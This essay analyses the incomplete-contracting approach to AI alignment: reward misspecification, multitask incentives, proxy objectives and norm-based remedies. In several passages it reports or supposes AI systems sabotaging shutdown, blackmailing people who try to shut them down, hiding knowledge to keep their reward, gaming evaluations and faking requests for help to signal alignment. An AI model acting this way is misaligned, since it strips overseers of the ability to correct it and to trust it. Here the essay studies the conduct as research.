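# Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield on incomplete contracts, social norms and AI alignment

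## Why contracts and reward functions are both incomplete

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial system to act on what the people it affects actually value. In April 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield posted a long preprint proposing that the law and economics of contracts could help with this problem. Hadfield-Menell was then a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, was at the University of Southern California and had moved to the University of Toronto by the following year. A condensed version, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), appeared in January 2019 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

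Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems fail to write down everything they want for much the same reasons that people who draft contracts do. They add that contracts work anyway because norms and law supply what the parties left out, and conclude that AI systems will need the same kind of support. This conclusion depends on the two failures having similar causes, which is less obvious than it looks.

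### Principals, agents and peas

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. The agent has her own aims, and the principal cannot watch everything she does. In theory, the principal could solve this problem with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A court might enforce the contract, or other people might, by criticising or shunning whoever breaks it.

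The preprint's example is a sale of 100 pounds of peas. A buyer and a farmer can put the weight, price and delivery day in one line. To make the contract complete, they would also have to specify whether the peas are fresh or dried, what the farmer owes if frost kills half the crop, who bears the loss if a bridge closure delays the truck by a day, how much mould is too much, and what happens in every other circumstance either of them would care about. Nobody writes a contract that detailed. People write incomplete contracts, which leave some circumstances or actions uncovered, and the exchange usually works anyway.

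Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the complete contract as one that "perfectly aligns the agent's incentives with the principal's objective." This slightly overstates what a complete contract achieves. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, calls a contract complete if it covers everything that can ever happen. The principal may still lose something under such a contract because the agent hides her effort or knows things that he does not. So some misalignment between principal and agent does not come from gaps in the contract, and a designer who closed every gap in a reward function could still face a system that conceals what it does.

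A reward function plays roughly the same role for an AI system as the pay clause in a contract does for a worker. It assigns a number to states and actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to maximise the total. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward function as written and what the relevant people value, whether designers, users or bystanders.

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. In *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, a set of slides from May 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used this case, the standard illustration at the time, to introduce what they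 called the reward design problem. A similar problem arises in contracts. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) models a seller who may find a loophole in the description of a widget and put effort into making a different widget that also fits the wording.

### The reasons, side by side

The conference paper pairs the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons rewards are misspecified. The table below lists these pairs with an example for each. Some examples come from Hart's lecture and some from *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Gillian Hadfield co-wrote. Except for the boat example, the rest are invented.

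| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody thinks of every case | A power plant needs pure coal; ten years on, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters (Hart) | Nobody thought of the lagoon in the boat race |
| Costly drafting, costly engineering | Buyer and farmer skip the frost clause because a lawyer costs more than the peas | A developer stops collecting human judgements because annotation is expensive (Stanczak and colleagues) |
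| Terms nobody can verify, rewards nobody can implement | A private prison's contract covers food and hygiene but not, in any adequate way, the quality of the guards (Hart) | "No harmful bias" has no fixed translation into a number, since both words depend on context (Stanczak and colleagues) |
| Planned renegotiation, planned iteration | Landlord and tenant fix the rent for two years and agree to talk again | A company releases a model with a rough reward and retrains it when users complain |
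| Planned completion by a third party | The parties write "reasonable care" and leave the rest to a judge | A developer leaves "helpful" undefined, and paid raters settle it by choosing between answers |
| Strategic behaviour | A seller who expects a problem keeps quiet, since asking for a clause would give it away | A designer deliberately withholds information from a system; a system hides what it knows in order to keep its present reward |

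The first two rows carry over without strain. The third carries over with a date attached. A judge's inability to see whether a guard is competent changes slowly, if at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define the AI counterpart as a learning problem that known techniques cannot solve, and known techniques change every year. (A related trouble, the multitask problem, arises when pay for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.)

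In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart point out that contracting parties often leave out events they could easily foresee and describe, planning to renegotiate if those events occur. They explain that a clause about one event settles arguments if that event occurs, but also gives the parties a reference point that can make it harder to bargain over something else. This reason has no counterpart in ordinary reward design, where developers postpone specifying part of the reward because they will have more information later.

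Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the parallel weakest in the last row, and they say so in a caveat that appears in the preprint but not in the shorter version. Two parties draft a contract, and each may know something the other does not, whereas a reward function usually has one author, or one company, and is written before the system it is meant for exists. The paper's main present-day example is "adversarial blinding", a technique for training a system on plentiful data from one setting so that it works in another. This is strategic only in a loose sense. The other example is a robot that foresees a rewrite of its reward and withholds information to prevent it. That robot would be strategic, but they considered this possible only for systems more advanced than those that existed in 2019.

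### How unavoidable?

In the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "largely unavoidable." This could mean that a complete specification would take too much time and money, that nobody achieves one in practice, or that one is impossible in principle. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader can easily mistake one for another.

Most of the paper's reasons support the claim about cost: thinking takes effort, drafting takes money, and verification requires courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield introduce planned renegotiation and third-party completion as cases where a complete contract is "feasible but not optimal", which means it is possible in those cases. The claim about practice also has wide support, though as an observation about contracts rather than an argument. Tirole's survey of the field, *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), reported near-unanimity among economists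 that real contracts are, or at least appear, quite incomplete.

Showing that a complete reward function is impossible in principle would take a stronger argument. *Unforeseen Contingencies* makes one for contracts. It models two people who want to insure each other, where any description of an event can mention only finitely many features of the world. If the ideal contract depends on those features in a sufficiently intricate way, no description captures the relevant events even approximately, although both people can still compute what they expect to gain. This result holds for a particular kind of environment, so applying it to reward functions would require showing that reward design is of that kind.

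Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do make one argument of the stronger sort. They cite the finding from social choice theory that no coherent measure of social welfare can be based only on individuals' own assessments of their utility, so some people's values will always lose out. This is a reason to doubt that any reward function could suit everyone, but it gives no reason to think that a reward function for one person must leave cases uncovered.

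### Contingencies nobody can describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999) proved a theorem that is awkward even for the modest reading. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* shows that parties who cannot describe the future may lose nothing by it, provided that they can put probabilities on their own future payoffs. The power plant's owner cares about ash only because it affects what the coal is worth. So the parties can write their contract in terms of payoffs now and fill in the physical details later.

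The hard part is to keep everyone honest when the time comes. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a worked version. A seller spends money on research that raises a good's value to the buyer. The buyer spends money on a component that lowers the seller's production cost. A court can see neither the spending nor the value nor the cost, but both parties know the value and the cost by the time they trade. Under the contract the buyer announces the value, the seller announces the cost, and the price is

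price = announced value + announced cost + a constant.

If both tell the truth, the seller's profit is the good's value minus her research spending, plus the constant. She therefore spends the amount that is best for the pair, and the same reasoning applies to the buyer.

But the buyer would like to announce a low value, since that lowers the price. Suppose the good is worth 100 to him and he announces 60. If the seller challenges him, he pays her a fine, and she offers him a choice between buying the good for 80 and no trade. A buyer who valued the good at 60 would decline. This buyer accepts because he gains 20, which shows that he understated the value. If he had declined, the seller would have had to pay double the fine for a false challenge. A buyer who foresees this tells the truth, so no one pays a fine.

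This ingenious construction removes one popular explanation of why contracts have gaps, but it is less clear that it weakens the case about AI. The seller can challenge the buyer only because she knows that 60 is false. An AI system that knew its designer's values that well would already have overcome a large part of the alignment problem.

The theorem also has a key condition that, as Maskin and Tirole note, fails in the standard principal-agent model, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow. Maskin and Tirole's example is a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Once a widget exists, its colour does not affect what anyone wants, so no later choice between offers will reveal it, and the contract has to mention colour in advance. The same problem arises when a language model finds the answer key to a mathematics problem instead of solving it. The user gets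 the same correct answer and likes it equally well, so asking her afterwards how much she likes it will not reveal the difference, and the designer has to think of answer keys beforehand.

### What if the parties can renegotiate?

Hart and his co-author John Moore raised a different objection. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), they had already found that the parties' freedom to replace a contract with a new one limits what a built-in procedure for revising its terms can achieve. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1998), they responded directly to Maskin and Tirole's criticism with a model in which contracts really are incomplete.

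The weak point in the worked example is the double fine. The seller cannot pay it to the buyer, because he would then profit from making a correct challenge fail, so she must pay it to an outsider. But just before she pays, she and the buyer would both gain by splitting the money between themselves, and once the buyer expects a share, the threat no longer keeps him honest.

Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a coin toss. On heads the seller pays the buyer a large sum, and on tails the buyer pays the seller the same sum. The buyer gains nothing on average, but the larger the sum, the more a risk-averse seller dislikes the toss.

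Hart writes that the reply to Maskin and Tirole works if both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties, and can always renegotiate after the procedure ends. He is not comfortable with these assumptions. He also knows of no real contract that uses a mechanism of the Maskin–Tirole type, eighteen years after their paper, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. Jacobson (2016), in *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, reports that the economist Luigi Zingales credited Hart with "the intellectual courage to admit defeat."

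The gaps can still be called "largely unavoidable", but for a narrower set of reasons. The best remaining explanation is that people are bad at foreseeing and calculating, which is the first row of the table. Maskin also acknowledges that his argument requires people to be very good at forecasting payoffs, and he suggests bounded rationality as a promising explanation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could have used this point, but their conference paper cites Maskin and Tirole only once, for contingencies that enforcers cannot verify at reasonable cost, and does not discuss the theorem.

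The theorem is encouraging, within limits, for a designer who can ask people about outcomes later, because she need not list every contingency in advance. She needs people who can tell how good an outcome is once they see it, and a procedure that keeps their answers honest. Hart and Moore object that such a procedure works only while everyone expects her to stick to it. A developer who patches the reward after every embarrassing failure has not committed to any procedure, and a system that anticipates the patches could influence them by choosing what to show people. The objection has little force if the system cannot anticipate its own retraining, because the developer then rewrites the reward without needing the system's consent.

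### A language model's contract

Stanczak and colleagues apply the contract idea to large language models, where developers fit much of the reward to human judgements. They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*). Here *a* is the agent's action, which they treat as a probability distribution over possible outputs, and *r* is a reward function that gives a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to each prompt *x* and response *y*. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits *r* so that the probability of a rater preferring *y*₁ to *y*₀ is

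exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₀)].

When two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either one, and when one response scores a point higher, the rater picks it about 73 percent of the time.

The authors locate the gaps in *r*. No one can go through all possible responses, so the comparisons cover only a small sample. Even within that sample, values are hard to quantify, people disagree, and a rule that suits one context may be ambiguous in another. These points support the claim about cost and difficulty. But the authors go from calling a complete contract "practically infeasible" to calling complete specification "fundamentally impossible" without arguing for the stronger claim.

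Some of the contract terms also translate poorly to AI. They write that a model "accepts or rejects" the contract, and that rejection shows up as a failure to converge on the desired output, but a model that fails to converge has not turned down an offer. They also treat the user's prompt as the contract proposal, although the developer assigns rewards during training, before the user types anything.

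The contract analogy tends to hide another difference. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, a judge or the parties can notice the omission and fill it. Gaps in a fitted reward function are harder to notice because it returns a number for every prompt and response, including those unlike anything a rater saw, and nothing in the number distinguishes a good estimate from a bad guess.

Stanczak and colleagues mention a model that might learn to write long answers because length scores well. A documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had asked users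 about outcomes after the event, on a very large scale, and there is no reason to think they lied. But Maskin and Tirole's theorem assumes that people know their own payoffs by then, and a thumbs-up records what pleased someone at the time, which may differ from their payoff.

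## What contract economics suggests for reward design

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise an objection to their own argument, based on a "seemingly critical difference" between people and AI systems. A farmer wants money and free time before she meets any buyer, and a contract gives her a reason to serve the buyer's ends as well as her own. An AI system has no such prior interests. Its designer sets its goal, so in principle the two share it, and a theory of incentives seems unnecessary.

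Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the system receives the designer's goal only as a written reward function. Where that function differs from the goal, the system scores well through actions that harm the designer's interests, and she benefits from correcting it. This conflict of interest requires no malice or foresight in the machine. They call a system in this position weakly strategic. The boat-racing agent is an example, though it had no concept of its designers. A strongly strategic system would resist correction by rewriting its reward function, altering its hardware or manipulating people.

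The reply establishes the conflict, but it doesn't show that all of contract theory applies. A wage changes what a worker does without changing her preferences, whereas training changes the system itself. Much of contract economics concerns how to get a worker to accept a job and how to compensate her for bearing risk, and a designer faces neither problem with a weakly strategic system. The economics of measurement applies most easily to reward design.

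### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, attribute this to the multitask problem, which arises because most jobs mix tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are not. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. In 1994, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy added the case of a car repair shop where mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair start misleading customers about what needs repairing.

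An example with invented numbers shows how a weaker incentive can produce more valuable work. Suppose a courier's work is worth √speed + √care to her employer, where speed and care are the units of effort she puts into each, and he can measure only speed. With a large bonus for speed, she puts in 10 units of effort, all of it into speed, and the work is worth √10, or about 3.16. On a flat wage she puts in only 6 units, but she has no reason to favour either task and splits them evenly, so the work is worth √3 + √3, or about 3.46. The bonus would have to draw 12 units of effort to match the flat wage.

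Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but cannot reliably reward it for making room for other drivers. They suggest that the designer reward speed less than she could, and in some cases leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

This advice relies on the six units of effort the courier makes without a bonus. An untrained network that receives no reward learns nothing, so it has no equivalent of the flat wage. A language model does, because it has already learned a great deal from human writing before it receives any reward. Developers also usually add a penalty for moving far from that starting point. A weak reward then preserves whatever care the model learned from the writing.

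Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build this into a model. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality has true weight *w* and reward weight *r*, the agent acts as though its weight were

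λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if not.

They prove that the uncovered qualities generally get less effort than the principal would choose. The courier's unpaid care corresponds to (1 − λ)*w*, and it vanishes as λ approaches 1.

Wang and Huang also prove that coverage shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things to check grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. This result depends heavily on how they count coverage. They count a reward model that reads everything the agent did and returns one score as covering one quality. But a single score equal to the principal's true value would cause no distortion, so the number of scores is a poor measure of how much an evaluator covers.

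### When the proxy leaves something out

The courier's employer gets less than he could have had. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worse case, in which an incomplete objective leaves the principal worse off than if she had never switched the system on.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are feasible. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it changes the world step by step until it has maximized the proxy.

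Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only the first two attributes in the proxy. Suppose the attributes begin at an invented starting point of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, the proxy rises throughout. Utility first rises to 20, when each attribute is at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are near 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

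The loss in this example is limited, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which utility can fall below any level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states at or above any given utility form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The proof starts with any chosen level of utility and takes the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states that reach it. From there, the robot can still reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use what this frees to increase a proxy attribute, which raises the score. A robot that keeps raising the score must therefore eventually drop below the chosen level.

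The theorem depends heavily on the constraint, which tightens whenever any attribute rises. All the attributes therefore draw on one pool of resources, and at the limit more of one requires less of another. Attention, money and computing time often work like this. But tasks can also be complements, where effort on one makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) takes this possibility from the multitask literature. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy also improves coherence. They expect such links to reduce the distortion but not remove it. The theorem also concerns the long run and does not specify when the decline starts, so a system might do useful work for years before the attributes compete.

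Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under certain conditions. In one, the robot keeps every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting level, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to protect things that nobody listed.

The other remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot might behave in the worst possible way, the most utility she can guarantee herself is zero, by switching it off at once. She can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute omitted from the proxy only to raise one in the proxy. She then builds the proxy from the *J* attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resource, lets the robot work briefly, and chooses again. Each round leaves her better off until the leading attributes matter equally, provided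 that the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts and never obstructs an update. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state.

The human in this model knows how much every attribute matters, including the ones she leaves out, but she can only put so many in the proxy at one time. The remedies offer much less to a designer who has never thought of the attribute that is about to collapse.

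### Selling the firm to the agent

When a contract does not cover a situation, ownership determines who decides what happens. Grossman, Hart and Moore worked out the consequences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of an invention that needs a machine and a distribution channel. If the inventor's contribution is the hardest to write into a contract, perhaps she should own both, even if she is no expert in production or distribution. Ownership gives her bargaining power later, and so a reason to invest now. In the extreme case, the principal sells the whole business to the agent for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns and chooses the most productive action, as long as she can afford the price and is indifferent to risk.

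For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, selling the firm to an AI system would mean giving it the true human utility function. Since nobody can do that, they suggest a partial version, which rewards the system for the wider results of its work. In their example, the designers of a system that tags photographs on a social network might also reward it for the network's size, ad revenue and employee retention, and penalise it for bad publicity. They argue that when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all these measures because it offended widely shared values.

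This is in tension with the multitask advice to leave out some measurable outcomes. The two are compatible only if the new measures capture what the old ones missed. Ad revenue probably doesn't, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it as half of a harmful proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its main example, an agent can collect a large reward, *M*, by reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer mistakenly adds a reward of *M*/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to that goal, the agent earns the highest average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

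The idea carries over only if the company's results track what people value and training can trace a change in those results to a single photo tag. A system that can trace results this way might also learn that suppressing a news story protects its publicity score just as well as good tagging does.

### Systems that plan around correction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their remaining suggestions speculative, because in 2018 nobody knew whether strongly strategic systems would appear. By 2025, Hadfield and Koh could cite tests in *An Economy of AI Agents* in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that an agent puts all its effort into its output until it reaches some level of capability. Beyond that level, they suggest, further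 effort on output adds so little that the agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate.

The first suggestion comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. If a boss can overrule a subordinate and knows enough to do so, the subordinate has less reason to find things out, because the boss may reject her idea. The boss can sometimes get more initiative by staying ignorant, since this makes his promise not to interfere believable. An AI system that expected well-informed overrides might likewise investigate less, or share less of what it learned. But this would happen only if gathering information itself reduced the system's reward, the system predicted what its overseer knew, and its reward depended on whose choice prevailed. Keeping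 the overseer ignorant is also an unattractive remedy here, since it would defeat most of the purpose of oversight.

The second suggestion comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Suppose employers pay graduates 20 more, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 10 for an able applicant and 30 for a less able one (the numbers are invented). Only the able applicant takes the degree, so it reveals ability even if it teaches nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that human intervention is a greater loss to a misaligned robot than to an aligned one, because it moves the misaligned robot further from the action it prefers. Willingness to ask for human input could therefore signal alignment. They recognize that counting requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only where it already agreed with people and act alone elsewhere.

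Spence's less able applicant forgoes the signal because its premium of 20 is less than its cost of 30. A misaligned system that expected far more freedom once people trusted it would stand to gain a much larger premium, so it would ask for help as readily as an aligned one. Asking for help therefore works best as a signal for systems that do not plan far ahead, which are also the least likely to deceive anybody.

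The third suggestion is a buyout. When a contract turns out to require the wrong action, the principal has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and the old contract sets the terms of the bargain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a designer might likewise have to buy a powerful system out of its first reward function, and should write that function so that a small offer would be enough. This applies only if the system can resist a rewrite. The designer must also have something to offer that the system values under its present reward function, and the system must expect to receive it. It has little reason to expect this if the offer is to be honored after the rewrite, because the new system will no longer value what she promised the old one. They also mention that a system uncertain about the true reward may value correction as information, which would make payment unnecessary. This works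 only if the system is uncertain about the right things, because a system confident in the wrong reward would see no value in being corrected.

### Weak principals and capable agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano feared that influence-seeking systems would game every standard and eventually take control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this fear did not fit what economists know about agency failures. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed that literature and concluded that it provides little evidence for or against Hanson's argument.

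One reason is that, after an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its result. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the catastrophic surprise that people worry about. The few that drop this assumption mostly reach conclusions that their makers had already built into them. Stuart Armstrong had already objected, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that the literature assumes there are institutions able to detect and punish abuse.

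In a comment on their post, Hanson replied that he had claimed only that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI is radically different. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions. He is right about simple models, but the papers on weak principals are still missing.

Carlier and Davidson's criticism is weaker against Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield than against Hanson. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's "contract" is a reward function, which training enforces without a court, and the multitask result does not require a clever principal. The remedies are more vulnerable to the criticism because they require somebody to notice which attribute is falling, or to tell a serious request for help from an empty one, and a principal who understands less than the agent may be unable to do either.

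Recent work has mostly avoided this problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2019 paper as mostly conceptual and turns the idea into an optimisation problem that a developer can solve, with the language model as the agent. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is the company that provides the model. Companies have ordinary interests, so contract theory applies with little adjustment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more ambitious and argues that economists had already defined the forms of covert disobedience that AI researchers now call scheming.

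Whether AI systems respond to incentives as the economic models require is an empirical question. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that a contract is an incentive only if the system's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring that response. Hadfield and Koh are also wary, citing work, some of it by Hadfield-Menell, that questions whether language models have stable preferences.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) comes closer to the gap that Carlier and Davidson identified in the literature. Its principal and agent disagree about how the world works, and the principal offers contracts partly to learn what the agent believes. But the principal's model is correct and the agent's is mistaken, which is the reverse of the case that Carlier and Davidson found almost no work on in 2020.

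## How norms and law fill the gaps

The remedies from economics change what the reward function rewards or how the designer can correct it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on the lesson from contract law that people rarely rely on the written contract alone.

Their main example comes from Dario Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward per box. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function does not mention vases, so the robot ignores it and knocks it over. Now suppose that the carrier is a hired worker, whose contract pays her per box and also says nothing about vases. She walks around it. The argument built on this contrast has five steps:

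1. Nobody can write a reward function that covers every case.
2. The worker's contract has the same gap as the robot's reward function.
3. She still avoids the vase, because she expects her community to treat breaking it as wrong.
4. So something outside the contract completes it.
5. A robust solution to AI alignment will therefore also have to draw on norms outside the reward function.

The third step relies on implied terms, which are unwritten obligations that courts or custom add to a contract. Here the implied term penalizes the worker for breaking the vase. The employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, or she might just feel ashamed. Both sides can work out such terms in advance. The worker can expect that she will have to avoid breaking things but won't have to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Being able to predict these terms makes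 both sides more willing to sign a contract with gaps.

But the worker might have other reasons to avoid the vase. She may guess that her employer likes it, in which case a robot that had learned his preferences would do just as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give two harder cases. In the first, the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about broken vases. The worker should then go straight through, so a rule against breaking things fails. In the second, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, so a rule that medical need comes first fails too. Still, a robot that asked the patients what they wanted would handle the sacred vase quite well, so these cases are better evidence against fixed rules than against learning preferences.

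The fifth step is the largest leap, since machines might fill gaps differently from people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield introduce it with "we conjecture", but by the end of the paper they write that alignment "will inevitably require" tools for reading norms, which is harder to defend.

### Shared labels and voluntary punishment

Normative structure means the norms, laws and institutions that a group uses to classify actions as punishable and to punish them. The idea comes from a model that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. In the model, a classification institution labels every action as punishable or not. The institution could be a court, a council of elders or simply custom, which people learn by watching what others do and criticise. Ordinary members of the group then carry out third-party punishment, penalising people who did not wrong them personally.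 The penalty can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to do business.

The people in the model are self-interested, so they need a reason to punish. Suppose a baker cheats a customer. A boycott hurts him only if most of his customers join, and everyone who joins has to walk further for bread. A customer who boycotts alone walks further and changes nothing. She will join only if she expects the others to, and they will act together only if they agree on what counts as cheating. A shared classification gives them that agreement, but it does not fully explain why anyone accepts the longer walk. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people punish to signal their support for an order whose collapse would hurt them. Other researchers propose that people have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or that groups also punish those who fail to punish.

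Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that predicting norms is a different research programme from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in a group's behaviour and can differ from what most members want. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, describe research on college students who binge drank because each thought the others approved of it, although many privately disliked it. A confidential survey of these students' preferences would poorly predict how they would treat someone who refused a drink.

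The distinction between personal preferences and community norms is sound, but it may matter less for training methods than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest. Developers who ask raters which of two answers they prefer could also ask which one their community would object to, and train a model on the replies in the same way.

### A predicted judgment as a loss

Fines and ostracism are hard to apply to a robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore look to the penalties that people impose on themselves. People feel guilt and shame at judgments that they only imagine, and very young children object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned. A machine's counterpart would be a loss that applies whenever it predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful in context. One simple way to write this is

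total reward = task reward − *k* × *p*,

where *p* is the predicted probability of such a judgment and *k* is the weight it carries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going through the vase lets the robot deliver one more box, worth 1 point, and that *k* is 50. In an ordinary office *p* might be 0.9, so the loss is 45 and the robot goes around. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and no one there cares about vases, *p* might be 0.01, so the loss is 0.5 and the robot goes through. If the vase is sacred, *p* rises again and the robot has to find another way.

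Although the designer did not have to list vases, she had to choose *k* and train the predictor, and she can get either wrong. If she set *k* to 200, the robot would stop for the vase while the patients waited. Like a fitted reward function, the predictor can also make unnoticed errors in unfamiliar situations. The proposal therefore moves much of the specification problem into the predictor. This could still be an improvement, because communities constantly produce evidence about what they condemn, and a designer can use it without foreseeing each case.

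### When the norms run out

Norms and laws have gaps too, for many of the same reasons that contracts do. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell accept this objection in a 2026 essay on AI and democracy, written with Rakshit Trivedi, but reply that classification institutions exist largely to deal with such gaps. For example, a court can decide a case that no statute covers, because people accept its authority to do so.

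They propose similar bodies for AI agents to consult, which they call Model Specification Institutions. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a standard, produce examples and reward models for training, and answer agents' questions as they arise. Democratic procedures would determine who sits on these bodies, so AI companies could not pick the members themselves.

In one case in the essay, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop one of them. In the first version, that supplier had opposed the official's re-election. If the retailers' trade association has set up an institution with a standard that agents should resist political pressure, that general standard is probably enough for the agent to ignore the message.

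In the second version, the supplier has been accused of unfair labour practices. The agent has to find out whether a court has confirmed this and whether the labour rules are themselves controversial. In the third version, the supplier has insulted a wealthy resident. Dropping the supplier might uphold a norm of civility, or it might do the resident a favour that ordinary citizens would never get. The agent could refer this question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict. The model's operators would regularly check its predictions against real verdicts.

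The proposal avoids an endless series of incomplete texts because it ends with people who have the authority to decide. In practice, an agent that makes thousands of choices a day would mostly consult the predictive model, which, like any other model, can fail in unfamiliar cases. The institution mainly contributes legitimacy, regular correction and a standard that suppliers can also read. Joining is voluntary in this example, so a retailer who wants to please the official can decline. In the essay, a city or state could require agents by law to comply on matters too important to leave to choice.

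An early experiment gives some support to the idea that a visible standard helps. In 2024 Trivedi and colleagues, in *Altared Environments*, trained 16 agents in a game where they plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster the more one colour dominates, but planting earns nothing, and half the agents prefer red berries while the other half prefer green. Any agent can zap another, which costs the target 10 points. The experiment compared three conditions:

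- Agents could zap freely, with no rule about whom to zap.
- A hidden rule made red the correct colour. An agent gained 10 points for zapping one that was not marked as a red planter, and lost 10 for zapping one that was.
- The same rule applied, and an "altar" in the middle of the map displayed a red berry.

Agents that zapped freely never settled on a colour. In every other condition, one colour came to make up over 95 percent of the berries, but the agents with the altar earned more throughout training. They also increasingly punished the right targets, whereas agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing.

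The altar always showed red, so it remains unclear whether these agents would have followed one that showed green. The paper leaves altars that change to future work. The game also rewards agents for punishing correctly, so it doesn't address why anyone would choose to punish.

### Enacted law and company rules

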